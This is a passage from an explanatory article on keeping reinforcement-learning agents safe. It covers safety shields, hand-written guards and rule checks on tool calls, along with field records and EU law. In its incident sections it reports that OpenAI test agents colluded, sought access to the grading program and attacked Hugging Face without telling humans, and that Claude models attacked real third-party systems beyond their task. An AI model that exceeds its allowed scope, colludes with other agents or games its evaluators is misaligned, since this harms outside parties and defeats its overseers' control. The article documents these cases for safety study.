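The threshold applies to each action separately. With a threshold of 1.5%, the shield always allows the vehicle to speed up with four free cells. If the vehicle does so in front of 70 walls during a shift, the probability of at least one collision is $1 - 0.9899^{70}$, or about 51%.

Engineers would prefer a shield that keeps the risk of a whole run within the limit and never interferes with a policy that already meets it. Heck and colleagues proved that no shield can always do both if it sees only the current run. In their example, a robot goes to building A or building B with equal probability. Each building has a safe route and an unsafe route that is certain to break the rule, and the limit is a 50% chance of a violation. A policy that takes the unsafe route in only one building, whether A or B, meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both breaks the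 rule every time.

When the robot is in A and chooses the forbidden route, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in B. If the shield allows the choice, it has to block the forbidden route in B to keep the total at 50%, which interferes with the policy that takes the forbidden route only in B. If the shield blocks the choice, it interferes with the policy that takes the forbidden route only in A.

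Heck and colleagues therefore give up some freedom to keep the safety guarantee. Their online shield at first allows only the safest actions and records what the agent tried to do. After each run, it adds a recorded choice to its list of allowed choices if even the riskiest policy on the extended list would meet the limit. If the robot tries the forbidden route in A first, the shield allows it there from the next run on and always blocks it in B. Updating the list during a run would be unsafe, because the shield could then allow the forbidden route in whichever building the robot was in.

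The shields were tested on agents trained only for reward. The table shows results with a limit of 20%. "Risk" is the probability of a violation, and "allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield let through. The simple probabilistic shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest action by more than a set amount.

| Task | No shield: risk | Zero-risk shield: allowed | Simple probabilistic: risk | allowed | Online: risk | allowed |
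|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9% | 100% | 6.2% | 87.0% |
| Small drone grid | 24.0% | 20.7% | 24.0% | 100% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Large drone grid | 91.2% | 16.0% | 13.9% | 91.5% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

On the first two tasks, the simple shield blocked nothing and the agent exceeded the limit. On the third, the simple shield met the limit and allowed more actions than the online shield did, but engineers couldn't have relied on that in advance. The online shield handled at least 700 decisions per second, compared with more than 2,000 for the zero-risk shield.

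### When the probabilities are unknown

All these shields need the exact probabilities, which engineers usually have to estimate. If a robot has tried an action 300 times without slipping, the obvious estimate of its slip rate is zero, and a shield that uses this figure will treat the action as perfectly safe.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the shield a range for each probability and make it assume the worst value in the range. The ranges come from the same kind of calculation as the ceiling after a clean test record. For a slip that never occurred in $n$ tries, the upper end is

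$$1 - (\tau/2)^{1/n}$$

where $\tau$ is the permitted chance that the range is wrong. If the model has 1,000 unknown probabilities and all ranges should be correct together with 95% confidence, $\tau$ is 0.00005. After 300 tries the shield must then allow for a slip rate of up to 3.5%, and after 20,000 tries for 0.05%.

This shield also gives each run a risk budget. Suppose the budget is 1.5% and an action fails with probability 1%. If the action succeeds, the remaining budget $x$ must satisfy $0.01 + 0.99x \le 0.015$, so $x$ is at most about 0.51% and the agent can't take another 1% risk in that run.

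Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe and that, under certain assumptions, the shield rules out no safe policy. This is compatible with the result about the two buildings because here the agent has to announce how it will divide its budget, which gives the shield the missing information about the other building. A robot that assigns a budget of 100% to A and 0% to B uses 50% on average and may then take the forbidden route in A. Having to announce the division also complicates the agent's choices, which can slow learning.

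In experiments on three simulated tasks, each in two variants, shields that used simple estimates often exceeded the permitted risk when data were scarce. The robust shields stayed within the limit but earned less reward until they had more data. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the ranges from the smallest samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the evidence for safety comes mainly from the proof.

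Very rare events are a problem here, as they were for the guarantees about temporal-logic tasks. The researchers therefore assume either that engineers know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability.

### Falling back on a second policy

Before each action, the shield in *RECREG* estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and the backup policy takes control afterwards. If the estimate is above the risk allowed for that step, the backup policy takes over immediately. The risks allowed for all steps add up to the limit for the run. With a limit of 5% and 100 steps, an equal split allows 0.05% per step. This is usually too cautious, so the experiments also used a budget that the program updates during the run.

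How strong the guarantee is depends on what engineers know:

- **Exact probabilities:** the limit holds from the first step of training.
- **A model learned from data:** the limit holds with high probability once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough. The required number grows with $(H/\varepsilon)^2$ times the number of states, where $H$ is how many steps ahead the shield looks and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With 20 steps, an error of 0.01 and 100 states, this factor is already 400 million.
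- **No model:** the agent learns the risk estimates directly. They become correct in the long run, but there is no guarantee for early training.

*RECREG* nearly always reached the required safety level in small environments, and most of its shortfalls were in the larger ones. When both methods had exact probabilities, *RECREG* earned more reward than a shield with announced budgets on all four tasks compared.

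A version with neural networks played the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. *RECREG* scored higher than the methods it was compared with and had a low violation rate over five seeds. However, the shield's forecasts came from a learned network, so the guarantee holds only if that network is accurate, and the shield brings back the opacity it was meant to avoid.

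### Building the model

Engineers who do know the environment still have to describe it in a form that a program can use. They can leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as a drone's destination, but they need to be sure that it doesn't. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) consider this work and the lack of convenient software the main reasons few researchers use shields.

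The tool TempestPy computes a shield and connects it to standard training software in a few lines of Python. MiniGridSafe, a companion set of grid worlds, automatically generates the model used to compute the shield. In one of these worlds, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an opponent. With a shield that assumed the opponent would always make the worst move for the agent, the agent learned the task quickly. Without a shield, it kept getting caught and its reward stayed low. In another world, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. Agents with shield thresholds of 1% and 0.1% fell into the lava only a few times during training, while the unshielded agent learned the task fairly well but kept falling in.

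The few falls are consistent with a working shield, since its threshold applies to each action separately. The bigger limitation is that the automatic translation relies on the grid world already being a program with exact rules, and nobody has such a program for a real warehouse. TempestPy also has to store every state individually, which restricts it to small models.

### Policies that depend on their shield

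A shield can change what the policy learns. Suppose the vehicle's network proposes speed 2 at $(2, 1)$ and the shield replaces it with speed 1. If the training algorithm credits the resulting reward to the original proposal, the network learns that speeding up there is a good choice. This does no harm while the shield is on, but the vehicle will hit the wall if someone switches the shield off.

Alshiekh and colleagues discuss this arrangement and an alternative that penalises the rejected proposal. They conclude that both require the shield to stay on after training, because even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions. *RECREG* gives rejected proposals a value of zero, the lowest possible in its setting, so that the policy doesn't keep proposing actions that seem rewarding but that the shield will never allow.

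The shield can also give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, but the agent then comes to depend on the shield, as it does when forbidden actions are removed during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* reports that agents with limited observations explored safely only while they had a shield.

Engineers should treat the shield as a permanent part of the product. A test with the shield on measures the combined system, so it may hide a policy that constantly proposes actions that would cause collisions. Recording how often the shield intervenes would reveal this. If interventions suddenly become more frequent, the agent may have entered unfamiliar surroundings, where the shield's model may be wrong too.

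### Switching the shield on only where necessary

Checking every action takes time. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks and examined the best five. In the simpler task, none of the five collided in 100 test runs, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. A further test without a shield gave collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%, consistent with the 3% ceiling implied by 100 runs without a collision. A shield eliminated the collisions and changed only 5% to 11% of the actions, but it increased computing time by a factor of 31 to 40.

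To run the shield less often, the researchers first use ε-ProVe, the approximate mapping method described earlier, to divide the possible inputs into regions that look safe or unsafe. The verifier Marabou then checks the regions that look safe and reclassifies any with a counterexample as unsafe. Another program merges the unsafe regions into a compact description, and the shield runs only when the robot's readings fall inside those regions. Mistakes in the approximate map therefore can't make the robot unsafe and can only make the shield run when it isn't needed.

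If a shielded decision takes 35 times as long as an ordinary one and the shield runs for 10% of decisions, the average decision takes $0.1 \times 35 + 0.9 = 4.4$ times as long, plus the time to look up the region. Running the shield for only some decisions saves energy and average computing time, but the slowest decision still takes 35 times as long, so a robot that must finish every decision within a fixed time still needs a computer fast enough for the shield.

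For the vehicle, the verifier also has to prove that the network chooses only actions that the shield would allow. Proving that the network never causes a collision in the next step isn't enough, since speeding up at $(2, 1)$ would pass that test.

### Guards written by hand

Engineers often add simpler protections without computing a safe set. In *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-based Modeling*, Katz describes DeepRM, a neural network that assigns computing jobs to machines. It sometimes tried to start a job that didn't exist, so its developers added code that replaced this choice with "wait". Such patches tend to accumulate as engineers find more faults, and it can become unclear which patch applies first.

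Katz proposes writing the guards as scenario rules. The network becomes one scenario that requests all possible actions, and the guards are other scenarios that can block some of them. The program then carries out the unblocked action that the network scored highest. This is the same mechanism as in the Aurora experiment, except that a blocked action doesn't happen.

A guard accounts only for the future steps that its author considered. Suppose an engineer protects the vehicle with the rule "never choose a speed greater than the number of free cells". At $(2, 1)$ this rule allows speed 2, which takes the vehicle to $(0, 2)$. There the rule blocks both speeds the vehicle can reach, so the program has no action left while the vehicle is still moving. The backward calculation would have found this state in advance and shown that the rule must also forbid speeding up at $(2, 1)$.

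## Records of agents in use

Most of the results so far come from simulations. Records from real buildings, aircraft and computer networks also show the effects of drifting sensors, badly written limits and people who can switch an agent off.

### Cooling two commercial sites

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that ran the cooling plants at two sites, a university campus and a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, a company that supplies building controls. Every five minutes the agent chose settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. It received a higher reward when the plant used less energy.

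The researchers, Trane and the facility managers wrote 59 limits on actions and 24 on sensor readings, each as an inequality. A simple limit on an action is $a_1 \le 42$, where $a_1$ is one chiller's temperature setting in degrees Fahrenheit. A simple limit on readings is $\max(o_1, \dots, o_T) \le 45$, which caps the highest reading of one sensor over the coming minutes.

To pick an action, the agent generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the limits on actions. Ten neural networks, trained on the plant's own records, predicted how each combination would affect energy use and the sensor readings. The agent kept a combination only if

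$$\mu + \sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions for a reading, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $u$ is the limit. If the networks predict 44.6°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.6, the sum is 45.2 and the agent discards the combination, although the average is below 45. From the remaining combinations it usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

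The limits on actions therefore always held, but the limits on readings held only if the predictions were accurate. The researchers didn't use penalties for these limits because they found it very hard to work out how large each penalty should be, the same difficulty as in the two-route example.

The building's management system also checked each of the agent's actions and could change it. Hand-written rules set how many chillers to run, because a chiller could switch on or off only once every two hours and the networks had a horizon of just 15 minutes. If the agent broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or found no permitted action, the old rule-based controller took over. Staff could also switch the agent off at any time.

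Unlike most records of use, this one compares the agent with the old controller. The two ran each plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the old controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger at a plant with a typical controller. But the agent saved least when the weather was hot and demand was high, so the figures may not hold for a hot summer.

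Luo and colleagues report that the agent met the limits on readings most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and others conflicted, leaving the agent with no permitted action. The researchers also saw the old controller take sensible actions that the agent's limits ruled out. They and Trane relaxed the limits in these cases, so the recorded violations partly measure how well people had written the limits.

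The agent also learned to work around a sensor fault. The water in the main pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, but a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the pipe. The agent set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the reading in the pipe to exactly 45°F and saved energy. This was a legitimate saving if the pipe's sensor was right, but if the chiller's sensor was right, the water was 2°F too warm even though the recorded temperature met the limit.

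*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this work as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It doesn't count the cooling of Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, for lack of a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to the one used there.

### The X-62A

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter modified so that software can fly it. The U.S. Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test agents that had learned air combat in simulation. The agents trained in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

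The agents had to observe safety guidelines, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, as well as combat training rules and weapons engagement zones, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Agents at an earlier stage of the programme had not yet learned to follow these rules.

People also helped to enforce the rules. According to DARPA (2023), a safety pilot was on board during the first flights to take control if anything went wrong. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks, with the aircraft passing within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

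*Flying* magazine reports that the agent obeyed all the training rules. The U.S. Air Force's *SECAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB* reports that neither Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, nor the safety pilot touched the controls during their 2024 flight. Because no pilot corrected the agent, the record of that flight reflects the software better than the record of a flight with interventions would.

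The programme manager declined to give the results of the first dogfights because they are classified, so outsiders can't tell whether the agents obeyed the rules while fighting well or by flying cautiously. The U.S. Air Force counts only 21 test flights, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Even if the software had stayed the same and the flights were independent, 21 flights without a violation would be consistent with a violation rate of up to 13%. DARPA reported no major problems on the first flights but some differences from the simulations, so a clean record in simulation would not have been enough.

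### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to break into a practice program through one particular weakness. Each agent was told to use only that weakness and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. OpenAI also intended to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other.

In July 2026 about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

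Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its systems on July 19 and connected the two events the next day. An earlier alert, on June 27, had led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7.

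The investigators learned a good deal about why the agents behaved as they did. Many tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to join these discussions.

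METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack. An AI system classified 97 of them as wanting to learn about the program that scored the test or gain access to it. The agents believed this program would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not built such a check.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, so they were not just misunderstanding a vague request, as may have happened in Hoang's chess example. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another agent refused to take part. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none of those agents went on to do so.

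OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program copied the original instead and received a reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer system became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Training is therefore a plausible cause, but only retraining the model without those rewards would show how much they contributed. The instructions and software the model ran with also mattered. In preliminary experiments, using those from OpenAI's products could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

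METR's account has its own limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which ended on July 13, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. The investigators also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

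### Claude models in outside systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers told the models to retrieve a piece of secret information from a fictional target. They also told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The testers did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. The models therefore broke an unwritten requirement to leave real third parties alone.

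In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then entered a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record.

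Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three, which Anthropic found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. The first three incidents comprised six runs, or about one in 24,000 of the transcripts in the first search, but this would be a violation rate only if every run searched could have reached outside systems.

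In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After learning more, it concluded in September that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task and that they had acted recklessly. Some of this evidence came from experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed what they saw. Stronger hints that the surroundings were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a written limit on which systems were in scope might have helped with that model.

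Anthropic found no single root cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in training transcripts but, unlike the probing that OpenAI observed, did not become more common as training went on. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

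### Checking tool calls against written rules

Verifiers can't yet prove how such large models will behave, but engineers can check each action before it takes effect. A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to another program, for example to run code or transfer money. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules about these calls. Each rule states which event activates it, which conditions to check and what to do if they are all true. For example, when a household robot is about to pour something, one rule stops it unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Other rules require the user's approval, substitute a different action or make the language model reconsider.

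The researchers tested the rules on simulated household tasks. The rules cut the share of dangerous requests the agent carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero in all ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds.

A second test used 750 risky programming requests. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's code did not contain the flaw those categories covered. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs, let 58 harmless ones run and blocked the other 275.

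These results provide little evidence of how well the rules handle unfamiliar dangers, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets. A language model given a tenth of the programming examples wrote rules that stopped 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some of these rules were too narrow and protected only the files named in the examples. One rule for the household robot was too broad and banned all pouring, even to water a plant.

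*NOMOS* (2026) reports that at least 36.8% of an unguarded agent's calls that changed stored data broke the written policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes a test in which blocking forbidden calls raised the share of tasks completed, because such a call could corrupt the data and make the task impossible to finish.

A program that applies rules exactly will also apply bad ones. *ToolGuardian* (2026) stresses that its rules are an executable policy, not a proof that the policy is complete. The OpenAI incident shows how hard it can be to write a complete policy. The agents first communicated through a service they were allowed to use for another purpose, so a rule that simply allowed or banned the service would have been too crude.

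### Separating the agent from its guards

Luo and colleagues' comparison measures the combined effect of the neural networks, the hand-written chiller rules, the filters and months of adjustment by engineers. The trials were too short to test the system without each part, so nobody knows how much of the 9% or 13% energy savings came from learning. The record of violations also covers the agent and its guards together, as in a test with a shield switched on. Operators could separate the two by publishing the actions the agent proposed alongside those the system carried out.

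In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks so that they could measure what the models could do. The incidents therefore reveal more about the models than ordinary use would, but they can't show how often the same models would cause harm with the safeguards on.

Publication also depends on whether operators search their records. A company that has never done so will have nothing to report, even if its agents have broken into something. Anthropic had an incident in January but did not search its records until about seven months later. A lack of published incidents is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

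However, real use can expose faults that nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The conflict between the limits on the cooling plants became apparent only when the agent had to obey all of them at once. Once engineers know about such a fault, they can write a test for it, as Anthropic has since done.

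### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep more of these records. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, document how it works and design it to log events automatically. They will also have to ensure people can oversee and stop the system, and report serious incidents to the authorities. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

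The Act exempts military systems, so it would not apply to the X-62A. It also exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market, so it probably would not have covered many of the tests in which the 2026 incidents occurred.
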